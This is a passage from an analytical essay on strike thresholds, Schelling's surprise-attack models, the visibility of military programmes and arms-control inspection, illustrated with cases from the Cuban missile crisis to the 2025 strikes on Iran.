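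The threshold also determines how much harm bad analysis can do. In the earlier example, an intelligence service counted one exercise as five independent signs and put the chance of attack at 71 per cent when it should have said 3 per cent. That mistake starts a war if the threshold is 20 per cent, but causes only needless worry if it is 83 per cent.

The formula also works for a preventive attack, if p is the probability that the rival is building something that would later let it dominate. The costs and benefits then lie years ahead and are easier to misjudge. The political scientist David Lake, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the Bush administration "grossly erred" before it invaded Iraq in 2003, because it left out the cost of governing the country afterwards. If B and C are both 400, a government that estimates C at only 100 will act on a threshold of 20 per cent instead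 of 50.

### Secure forces and short warning

The benefit of striking first depends mostly on what would survive if the other side struck first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling therefore measures a nuclear force by what would be left after an attack. Two hundred bombers that are safe on the ground may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

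Secure forces on either side lower B. A government whose own missiles would survive an attack loses less by waiting, and if its rival's missiles would survive, striking first does little to reduce the damage. A rival's secure forces also raise C, because an unprovoked strike would bring retaliation. Schelling concluded that Americans should hope there was no way to find Soviet missile submarines, even though the navy had to keep looking for one in case the Soviets discovered it first.

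Schelling also showed that more weapons can sometimes make a first strike less attractive. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at them has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country starts with 200 missiles, an attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. At the higher numbers, a rival that secretly builds a few dozen extra missiles gains almost nothing. Schelling considered the example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races. It also assumes that the attacker cannot see which missiles it has already hit.

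Short warning times raise B. A government with 20 minutes' notice might get most of its bombers into the air and its leaders into shelters, so the benefit of striking first would be only 20. If a neighbour then installs missiles that arrive in five minutes, the government no longer has time to save them, and the benefit might rise to 400. The same country's threshold could therefore fall from 83 to 20 per cent, the two figures above, within a few months. Soviet planners faced this kind of change when NATO prepared to deploy the Pershing II, although it is not known how large the change was.

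The formula also treats the choice as now or never. In practice, a government with a few hours can look again, and the next report may lower its estimate, but one with only five minutes has to act on what it already believes.

Going on alert can gain time, but Schelling points out that a full alert cannot last, because aircraft run out of fuel and crews get tired. If the enemy might wait for the planes to come down, the government on alert may feel that it has to strike before they land. Schelling wanted alerts that gave up some peak readiness so that they could last longer, and he wanted governments to use the days they gained for emergency negotiations. Governments would have to work out beforehand what to ask for, since they would not have time to come up with a workable demand during a crisis.

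### Fear of the other side's fear

The rival has a strike threshold too, and it may attack simply because it expects to be attacked. Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Each may also worry that the other has the same fear, and so on: "he thinks we think he'll attack; so he thinks we shall".

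In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into a war in this way. He gave each player a score of 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack at once, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one. He also gave each player a fixed chance, known to both players, of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, mechanical failure or a secret preference for war.

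In this game, attacking a peaceful rival lowers a player's payoff by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. Attacking a rival that is itself attacking raises it by 0.5, from −0.5 to 0. A player therefore does better by attacking only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, the expected payoff is 0.64 for waiting and 0.4 for attacking, so both wait. Each can see that the other has reached the same answer, so each still faces only the original 20 per cent chance of being attacked.

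If both chances are 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Both also attack if only one player is that dangerous, because the safer player attacks in self-defence and the dangerous one, knowing this, attacks too. Schelling concluded that among calculating players who know how dangerous the other is, fear of fear either leaves the risk at its original level or raises it to certainty.

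A spiral can still develop if fear makes each side more likely to attack by mistake. The man with the gun may be so nervous that he fires without deciding to. Schelling's better example is a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to launch its own forces on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may start accepting weaker evidence too.

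Whether the spiral dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose something raises one side's chance of a mistaken attack by 4 percentage points. If each side adds half a point of danger for every point the other adds, the increases settle at about 5.3 points for the first side and 2.7 for the second. If each adds nine tenths of a point, they settle at about 21 and 19. If each adds a full point, they never settle. In general, the spiral dies out when the product of the two responses is less than 1, so either side can stop it by not reacting. General Minter did something like this in November 1983 when he left his aircraft at their normal readiness despite the Soviet alert.

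Both sides would often be better off with less sensitive warning systems. In the simplest version of Schelling's model, where the two sides are equally dangerous, the best agreement would give neither side a warning system. But neither could check that the other was keeping a promise to react more slowly, because neither could observe how long the other's commanders would wait to be sure. Schelling therefore looked for changes that a rival could see. A government could reduce its own ability to achieve surprise, or even pay for its enemy's warning system. Similarly, a businessman might buy a second padlock for a shared vault if his partner could not afford one, so that neither could empty it alone.

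Schelling's calmer result also depends on both sides knowing how dangerous the other is. Without that knowledge, a small risk can spread. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries deciding whether to acquire new weapons, each unsure of the other's motives. A very small share of governments would arm whatever happened. A peaceful but easily worried government then arms because it might be facing one of these. That makes arming more common, which gives a slightly calmer government reason to arm, and so on. Under some conditions an arms race becomes certain, although nearly all governments would prefer to avoid it. Yet if the governments that always arm are rare enough, talking can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero, even when the messages are easy to send and not binding. The model concerns buying weapons, so it does not prove that willingness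 to strike first would spread in the same way.

Talk is probably less useful in a crisis. Schelling quotes the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who pointed out that meteors appeared on Soviet radar screens too. If Soviet bombers took off whenever this happened, they and the American bombers might notice each other over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that an attack had begun. Either government could telephone to say it was a mistake, but an attacker would say the same thing. The two governments would need some way to prove where their aircraft were going.

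Schelling therefore distinguishes an inspection system's ability to catch a lying government from its ability to help an innocent one prove its innocence. A radar network that a skilled attacker could evade might still let a peaceful air force put its planes where the other side could see them. He wanted governments to build inspection systems larger than they needed in quiet times, so that inspectors with working telephones would already be in place when both sides badly wanted the truth known.

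### Comparing hidden, half-hidden and open programmes

A simple model shows how visibility affects a rival that reasons without error. In the model, 10 of 100 military programmes are hostile and the other 90 are harmless. The rival knows these proportions and strikes any programme if it thinks the probability that the programme is hostile is above its threshold.

If the programmes are hidden, the rival has nothing to strike. If they are open, it strikes the 10 hostile ones and leaves the 90 harmless ones alone. Now suppose they are half-hidden, and the rival detects 60 per cent of the hostile programmes and 20 per cent of the harmless ones but cannot tell them apart. It detects 6 hostile programmes and 18 harmless ones, so each programme it detects has a 25 per cent chance of being hostile.

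| Out of 100 programmes | Hidden | Half-hidden | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes if the threshold is 20% | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| Mistaken strikes | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Hostile programmes left alone | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Strikes if the threshold is 30% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mistaken strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile programmes left alone | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20 per cent, half-hidden programmes provoke more than twice as many strikes as open ones, and three quarters of those strikes are mistakes. The rival has estimated the danger correctly and knows that most of its targets will be harmless, but with B at four times C, striking still leaves it better off on average.

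At a threshold of 30 per cent, the rival leaves every half-hidden programme alone, because a 25 per cent chance that a programme is hostile is no longer enough to justify a strike. It still strikes the 10 open hostile programmes, since it is certain about those. In this example, partial visibility therefore provokes the most attacks only if the threshold is below 25 per cent. For the threshold to be that low, the rival must think the benefit of forestalling a hostile programme is more than three times the harm of a mistaken strike.

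If the threshold is below 10 per cent, a rival that has seen nothing already has reason to strike, because it knows that one programme in ten is hostile. The table assumes that this rival has no target, but if it knew where to aim, it might attack a country without any specific evidence, and hiding would not protect that country. In this example, half-hidden programmes are clearly the most dangerous kind only for thresholds between 10 and 25 per cent.

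The owners and the rival would rank the three conditions differently. The owner of a harmless programme is in most danger when it is half-hidden, and equally safe when it is hidden or open. The owner of a hostile programme is safest when it is hidden and in most danger when it is open. The rival does best when programmes are open. With C at 100 and B at 400, it gains 4,000 in total from striking open programmes and 600 from striking half-hidden ones, after subtracting the losses from its mistakes. If the programmes are hidden, it gains nothing and all 10 hostile ones go ahead.

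The results are sensitive to the invented numbers. If only 5 per cent of programmes were hostile, a detected one would have about a 14 per cent chance of being hostile, and the rival would leave all the half-hidden ones alone even at the 20 per cent threshold. Better detection can also make a strike more likely. Suppose the share of hostile programmes is as it was originally, but the rival detects 90 per cent of hostile programmes and only 5 per cent of harmless ones. Two in three detected programmes would then be hostile. With a 20 per cent threshold, the rival would make far fewer mistakes than before. But with a 30 per cent threshold, it would strike about 13 or 14 programmes in every hundred, a third of them harmless, whereas with poorer information it struck none. A government that becomes slightly more open may therefore be in more danger before it becomes safer.

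### When hostile states react to the danger

The model fixes the number of hostile programmes at 10, however likely the rival is to strike them. But a government that was certain its hostile programme would be detected and struck would often not start one. If openness deterred all 10, the rival would have nothing to strike, and open programmes would be at least as safe as hidden ones for everybody.

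*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that when a rival can see perfectly whether a state is investing in new weapons, the rival's threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. When the rival may miss the investment, the state is tempted to finish the weapons in secret, before the rival can stop it. Knowing this, the rival may attack "even without conclusive evidence of militarization".

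Partial visibility deters hostile programmes less than openness does, because harmless programmes may be attacked too. If a programme is half-hidden and the rival strikes everything it detects, a harmless programme faces a 20 per cent chance of attack. Making it hostile raises the chance to 60 per cent, an increase of 40 points. If the programme is open, making it hostile raises the chance from zero to 100 per cent.

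Debs and Monteiro also conclude, surprisingly, that the more effective preventive wars are, the more often they hit states that were not arming. The simple model can be extended to show one way this could happen. Suppose the rival's strikes persuade half of the hostile governments to give up their programmes. The probability that a detected programme is hostile then falls to about 14 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent threshold, so the rival has no reason to strike. But if it stops striking, the hostile programmes return. The two sides may settle where the probability is exactly 20 per cent and the rival strikes some of the programmes it finds. Four in five of those strikes are mistakes. If war becomes more effective, B rises and the threshold falls. At a threshold of 10 per cent, nine strikes in ten would be mistakes, because fear of attack would have led most hostile governments to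 give up their programmes.

Lake has a good objection to applying such models to real decisions. In these models, mistaken wars result from uncertainty, but almost everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. A government that is already convinced doesn't weigh a 25 per cent probability against a 20 per cent threshold, so the important question is how it became so sure. The model can still describe the choice of a government that knows it is uncertain.

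Uncertainty can also make governments more patient. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises earlier models for assuming that states know in advance how the balance of power will shift. If states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and allow for being wrong, war remains possible but is less common than those models predict. A rival unsure how much a programme will achieve may reasonably wait to find out. Uncertainty about what the programme is for is different, and could have the opposite effect.

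### Responses short of a strike

A rival that sees a suspicious programme can build up its own forces, impose sanctions, or harden its defences instead of striking or ignoring it. Like dispersing a fleet, these measures usually have a much lower threshold than a strike.

Suppose that hardening leaves the rival 5 points worse off if the programme is harmless and 150 better off if it is hostile. Hardening is then worthwhile whenever the chance of hostility is above about 3 per cent. A strike still leaves the rival 100 worse off if mistaken and 400 better off if correct. For a half-hidden programme with a 25 per cent chance of being hostile, the average gain is about 34 from hardening and 25 from striking, so the rival hardens. Striking is better only above about 28 per cent. Adding the option to harden removes all 24 strikes from the half-hidden column of the table, though open hostile programmes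 could still be struck.

A limited response may also help a state learn whether its rival is hostile. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one has hostile aims. If the declining state does nothing, a hostile riser has a strong incentive to act friendly until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Limited containment reduces the reward for pretending, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In the model, this is enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even when the coming shift in power is large. However, containment also causes some unnecessary competition between states with compatible aims.

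### Why governments do not simply open up

The three-way model makes openness look very attractive to anyone with a harmless programme, because the rival in the model attacks only out of fear, so proof of harmlessness brings safety. Outside the model, a rival might also attack because it has discovered that its target is weak.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may secretly try to acquire advanced weapons, which costs money and may fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, and a big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is unlikely to hurt it. The small power does not know which type it faces.

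If inspections always reveal whether a small power is armed, an unarmed one can expect an opportunist to attack, so it has a strong incentive to arm. If it can refuse inspections, the opportunist has to worry that it may already be armed. This "deterrence by doubt" gives the small power some of the protection of real weapons without the expense, which makes it less likely to build them. Under some conditions, the ambiguity leaves both countries better off.

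Secrecy also has drawbacks. Some opportunists will attack a country that turns out to have weapons, when displaying them openly would have prevented the attack. And if weapons are so expensive that the small power would stay unarmed even under full inspection, the big power gains nothing by tolerating secrecy. If every small power that succeeded in arming announced it, silence would reveal that a country was unarmed. In the model, an armed small power may keep quiet because the big power cannot tell an ordinary government from one that might pass the weapons to terrorists, and would attack if an announcement made it suspect the latter.

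The choice between ambiguity and openness therefore depends largely on why the rival would attack. Openness protects a harmless state from a rival that strikes out of fear, but it can expose a weak state to one looking for an easy victory. Governments often do not know which kind of rival they have.

Even a rival that started with purely defensive motives may be tempted by what it learns. Schelling noticed that inspection conflicts with concealment. When missiles are accurate enough to hit anything their owners can locate, a country may have to protect its own missiles by moving and hiding them. An inspector who always knows where they are has a list of targets. He recalled that hurricane winds had once grounded a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force. Knowing that this might happen from time to time would have tempted the Soviets much less than knowing the days on which it had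 happened.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this conflict to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. But if monitoring reveals too much about the inspected state's other secrets, the inspecting state may do better by attacking or by using the information in an arms race. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspecting state needs no more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow. In their model, if inspection revealed only whether the state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

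Inspection can lower both a rival's suspicion and its threshold for striking. Suppose inspectors' notes would let the rival attack more precisely, reducing the loss caused by a mistaken strike from 100 to 40. With B at 400, the threshold falls from 20 to about 9 per cent. The inspected government is then safer only if inspection also brings the rival's suspicion below 9 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations about arms races that made up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Anyone could see a battleship under construction for years, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed close inspection.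 Britain refused inspection, partly because it would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of Soviet and American missiles, shows how governments can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Satellites could not reliably follow small missiles on mobile launchers, so in the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology and other secrets. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including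 a sensor at one missile factory that could identify a banned missile leaving the gates without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that its generals' objections came more from embarrassment than from real military risk.

The case is persuasive, since officials on both sides described the problem in these terms at the time. But Soviet policy was changing in many other ways in those years, and Coe and Vaynman cannot easily separate the effect of better inspections from that of the new leadership's wish for an agreement. In a more recent book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, in some cases leading states that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

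States can also reveal a weapon without inspectors, by testing it in public or letting a rival glimpse it. A secret weapon deters nobody, as with the unannounced Soviet doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a dilemma. A state has to reveal a capability to deter a rival with it, but if the capability works only while it is secret, revealing it may let the rival find a way to counter it.

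In the later *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal such a capability when they could replace it with another that does the same job, and when the rival may be unable to counter it even after learning about it. States have more reason to hide a unique capability that would be easy to counter. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the further risk that disclosure may spread the technology to others.

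This selection makes a rival's inference harder than in the three-way model, where chance determined which programmes it detected. If Green and Long are right, the capabilities a rival sees are disproportionately those that remain effective once revealed, so it cannot conclude that its opponent has none that are easy to counter just because it hasn't seen any. An impressive display may even make the rival wonder what else its opponent is hiding.

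Some governments leave a capability half-hidden on purpose. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes how a state can reveal just enough of a new weapon to make competitors spend money defending against something they only partly understand. This can work well if a competitor's threshold for a strike is high and spending is its only reasonable response. If the threshold is low, the same incomplete picture could lead the competitor to attack, and the revealing state seldom knows how high that threshold is.

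## What happened when rivals saw much, little or part of a preparation

In the three-way model, half-hidden programmes provoked the most strikes only when the rival's threshold fell within a certain range. Historical cases can test this only imperfectly, because governments do not publish their thresholds and seldom face the same preparation twice. But how much rivals saw varied widely from case to case, and historians now know fairly well what most of those preparations were for.

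### Missiles in Turkey and Cuba

In 1959 the United States agreed to base 15 nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, within range of Moscow. NATO had publicly approved such bases two years earlier, and Soviet leaders complained about them in speeches. The National Security Archive notes that American nuclear deployments in Turkey remained an official secret for decades. The Jupiter deployment was open only in the sense that Moscow knew what the missiles were and roughly where they stood.

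This knowledge did not reassure Soviet leaders. The Jupiters sat above ground on fixed launchers and needed fuelling before launch, so few would have survived a Soviet attack, which made them useful mainly for striking first. The Soviet Union did not attack them, but in the spring of 1962 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to put similar missiles in Cuba. He did this partly in answer to the Jupiters, but also to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to make up cheaply for the American lead in long-range missiles.

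Khrushchev insisted on secrecy, but in August 1962 the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, urged him to announce the deployment so that Washington could not accuse them of deception, according to the dwkcommentaries blog's *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. The two governments had negotiated a fairly ordinary defence agreement. The Militant, a socialist newspaper, reports that it was to last five years, that either side could end it with a year's notice and that Soviet troops had to respect Cuban law. Khrushchev meant to publish it only once the missiles were in place and America's November elections were over. After the crisis, his deputy Anastas Mikoyan told the Cubans that Moscow had expected the Americans to discover the operation halfway through and respond with a blockade. Mikoyan was trying to placate an angry ally, so his claim deserves some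 suspicion.

In August and September 1962, American intelligence saw Soviet ships unloading in Cuba and anti-aircraft missiles being installed, and heard refugees' reports of larger weapons. The preparation was still half-hidden, and most analysts chose the less alarming explanation. In a September estimate, they judged that Moscow was unlikely to base offensive missiles in Cuba. The danger of war rose sharply only after 14 October, when a U-2 spy plane photographed the unfinished missile sites. The photographs removed most of the doubt about what the Soviets were building, though analysts could not tell whether the warheads had arrived. President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards bombing the sites before they were ready. He chose a naval blockade, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

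The most dangerous days therefore came when Washington saw more, which counts against the claim that half-hidden preparations are worse. But the earlier secrecy made the discovery more provocative. Soviet officials had said that the weapons were defensive, and in September Kennedy had publicly warned against offensive ones. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later suggested that Kennedy chose that limit because he thought the Soviets had no intention of breaking it. If the Soviets had announced the missiles openly, as Castro wanted, Kennedy would not yet have committed himself to opposing them, and he would have had to object to an arrangement much like his own with Turkey. He might still have objected, and could have blockaded the island before the missiles reached it.

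American officials learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba had also brought dozens of short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Because no one in Washington knew about them, the weapons provoked no response, but they also could not deter the invasion that American generals were preparing.

Kennedy used secrecy too. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein shows from declassified papers that on 27 October Kennedy privately made a hedged promise to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The US Air Force dismantled them in April 1963, with orders to make them "unidentifiable". According to the National Security Archive, Air Force leaders knew nothing of the deal.

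### The Tallinn line

In 1964 an American satellite photographed a missile site under construction near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. The photographs could not show whether its interceptors were meant to stop bombers or ballistic missiles. The difference mattered because a defence against missiles might one day have protected the Soviet Union from American retaliation.

American analysts already expected the Soviets to build missile defences. The CIA's *NIE 11-3-65*, a 1965 intelligence estimate, could not predict their scale or timing with confidence, but forecast that by 1975 defences for the main cities, spread across 20 to 30 areas, could protect about a quarter of the country's people and over half its factories. The Soviets were building a missile defence around Moscow, which made a second one at Tallinn more believable. Later in the decade, most agencies came to think that the Tallinn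 system was for air defence. General Joseph Carroll, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected that their estimate was more confident than the evidence allowed and gave too little weight to the possibility of missile defence.

The United States responded by racing to develop missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets, so that a defender would need many more interceptors. Pentagon planners in the mid-1960s presented the work as a hedge that would let them deploy ways of penetrating a Soviet missile defence "if needed", within the warning time intelligence could provide. Developing the Poseidon submarine missile alone was to cost about $1.1 billion.

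The Tallinn line turned out to be the S-200, an anti-aircraft system. *How the S-200 lead Americans to arm ICBMs with MIRV warheads* (2019), a short blog post by Alert 5, presents the American decision to put multiple warheads on missiles as a direct result of the mistake, which is too simple. The Moscow defences were real, and multiple warheads were also a cheap way to cover more targets. The United States began deploying them in 1970, after most analysts had stopped believing in a Tallinn missile defence, and kept adding them after a 1972 treaty strictly limited missile defences on both sides. The half-seen sites helped start the programme, but it no longer depended on them by the time the mistake was clear. The Soviet Union deployed its own missiles with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, which put American missile silos at greater risk.

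*Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), another American intelligence estimate, attributed the Soviet effort in strategic defence primarily to the size and diversity of American attack forces. Moscow could have shown that the S-200 was no use against missiles only by revealing the system's limits, which would have helped American bomber crews. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control.

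### Egypt's mobilisation in 1967

In May 1967 Moscow told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff went to check and found no such build-up, but President Gamal Abdel Nasser had already begun sending his army into the Sinai desert. He made the move as public as possible, sending columns through Cairo in daylight. He then expelled the United Nations peacekeepers from the border and on 22 May closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. By early June about 100,000 Egyptian soldiers were in Sinai.

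Under the definitions used here, this mobilisation was half-hidden, like the exercise Egypt announced in its newspapers in 1973, although historians often call it open. Israel saw nearly all of it but had no way to check what the troops would do next, and the departure of the peacekeepers removed the only neutral observers. American intelligence thought the Egyptian army was in a defensive posture and that Israel would win quickly whoever struck first. Israeli generals feared losing their air force to a surprise attack, and the country could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

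The Egyptian army had planned an attack for late May, which Nasser called off, and historians have found no order for another. Menachem Begin, who was a minister in 1967 and later prime minister, said in 1982 that the troops in Sinai had not proved that Nasser was about to attack. Israel also had a reason to fight whether or not it expected him to attack, since it had long said it would treat a closure of the straits as an act of war.

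Even so, 1967 is one of the few wars that scholars regularly classify as preemptive. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and counted three that began by preemption. The other two were the First World War and China's entry into the Korean War. Reiter suggested that leaders often hold back, as Israel's did in 1973, because striking first does serious political damage.

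*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much larger share. Its best estimate is 29 per cent of 79 major wars since Napoleon, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. The share is larger partly because it includes preventive wars as well as preemptive ones. Together, the two counts suggest that fear of a rival's future strength has started more wars than fear of an attack within days. Neither count shows how often a partly seen preparation leads to an attack, because both leave out the many crises in which governments saw alarming signs and waited.

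### Announced exercises and the Stockholm rules

In September 1986, less than three years after the Able Archer 83 exercise, 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and all their European allies, agreed in Stockholm to make large exercises in Europe easier to recognise. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that each state had to give 42 days' notice of any manoeuvre involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. NATO had wanted lower thresholds. The previous rules, agreed in Helsinki in 1975, called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and let states choose whether to invite observers.

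The new rules made observers compulsory at exercises with 17,000 troops or more, or 5,000 for amphibious landings and parachute assaults. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse, and had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours. Governments also had to exchange calendars of the coming year's exercises. For the first year, a statement attached to the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) allowed activities with more than 75,000 troops only if they appeared in calendars exchanged by 15 December 1986.

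A government could easily announce an exercise to hide preparations for an attack, but the inspections made this harder, because it would have had to let foreign officers walk around among its troops. The rules also made an unannounced build-up more informative. If peaceful governments nearly always announce their large exercises, 20,000 soldiers who appear near a border without notice are much stronger evidence of an attack than they would be otherwise.

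Able Archer 83 would have fallen outside these rules, because the thresholds applied to troops in the field and a command-post exercise has few of them. Governments could also call snap exercises without the 42 days' notice if the troops themselves had no warning. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987. In the following years, no participating state is known to have mistaken an announced exercise for an attack. The rules were only part of the reason, since Soviet relations with the West were improving quickly for other reasons.

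In February 2022, Ukraine used the successor agreement, the Vienna Document, to ask Russia to explain the troops near Ukraine's border. Russia had described the deployments as exercises, but it did not answer the request and invaded within two weeks. The procedure could not stop the attack, but Russia's silence was a useful warning because a government holding a real exercise could easily have answered.

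### Osirak

Iraq's Osirak reactor was much more open than the Tallinn line or the missiles in Cuba. France supplied it, French technicians worked at the site, and Iraq had declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog. The agency's inspectors found no diversion of nuclear material. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed the reactor before it began operating.

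The inspectors could check what Iraq was doing with its nuclear fuel, but not what it would do with the reactor in five years. Israel feared that Iraq would secretly make plutonium between inspections, or learn what it needed and then leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and the IAEA thought that the inspectors or the technicians would notice any secret production. Begin, by then prime minister, also had reasons to act at once. Once the reactor was working, bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and he might have lost the 30 June election to a party more reluctant to strike.

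Scholars still dispute whether Osirak would have led to a bomb. Saddam Hussein's government was interested in nuclear weapons, but the reactor was poorly suited to making large amounts of plutonium under French supervision. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a specialist on nuclear proliferation, argues that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, although it also pushed the country onto a slower technical path. Inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s but did not discover that programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

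Outsiders condemned the Osirak raid, but many later admired it. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon released, says Osirak and Cuba offer "confusing and contradictory" lessons about the world's tolerance for preemption.

### Iraq before 2003

After its defeat in 1991, Iraq promised to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It tried to hide some of the weapons, and the inspectors caught it lying. Saddam then had the remaining weapons destroyed in secret, without records, so his government could not later prove they were gone. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that Iraq had completely dismantled its banned programmes by the end of the 1990s.

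The United States had no embassy in Baghdad and relied on satellites, defectors and intercepted conversations. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepts to the United Nations, as proof of a cover-up, in which Iraqi officers ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived. Iraqi records captured after the invasion showed that the officers had feared the inspectors would find traces of a programme that had ended long before, so the clean-up helped to cause the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

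For years the standard explanation was that Saddam had deliberately kept others in doubt about his weapons. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, the American official who led the search for weapons after the invasion, had concluded that Saddam did this mainly to deter Iran. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes Duelfer's finding that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. On this account, Iraq fits the models in which a weak state gains some safety by refusing to prove that it is unarmed.

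Helfont disputes that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons. Historians have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and the general who described it as "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew the claim. In the late 1990s, Saddam privately told his own leadership that nothing was left, "not even one screw". Many senior officers told investigators that they had been unsure, but Helfont points out that some of them were trying to escape blame for the regime's crimes. The documents are better evidence than those interviews. Saddam may still have hoped to rebuild his weapons one day, but that would not mean he was bluffing.

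Iraq's failure to prove its innocence had other causes. Saddam had given the job of hiding weapons to his Special Security Organization, which also protected him from coups. To explain the old deceptions, he would have had to open that agency to inspectors. American intelligence, which was trying to overthrow him, had infiltrated the inspection teams. His refusal looked like evidence of hidden weapons. Braut-Hegghammer calls a further problem the "cheater's dilemma". When Iraq admitted past violations, American officials treated the admissions as more proof of dishonesty and increased the pressure. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would be under sanctions whether or not it let inspectors in.

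Partial visibility contributed to the American mistake, but it does not fully explain the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in nearly four months. The United States could see more in March 2003 than it had a year earlier, and it invaded anyway. Officials who were already convinced took the lack of discoveries as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, and some of them wanted to remove Saddam whether or not he had such weapons.

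### Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and nuclear scientists. The United States later joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days. Inspectors had been visiting Iran's main enrichment plants, which raise the share of the uranium isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs. They knew a great deal about the uranium but much less about the rest of the programme.

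By 17 May Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, almost 50 per cent more than in February, according to an IAEA report described by Fortune (2025). That is a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. A second IAEA report found that three undeclared sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that this second report also found "no credible indications" of a current one.

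This was less reassuring than it sounds, because inspectors could see less of Iran's nuclear activity than before and could have missed a bomb programme. Iran had stopped applying a rule that requires states to tell the IAEA about new facilities as soon as they decide to build them. On 9 June the agency's head told its board that this had significantly reduced its ability to verify that the programme was peaceful (IAEA 2025). On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations and stated that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

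Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, 2025). She added that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, but that Iran's uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

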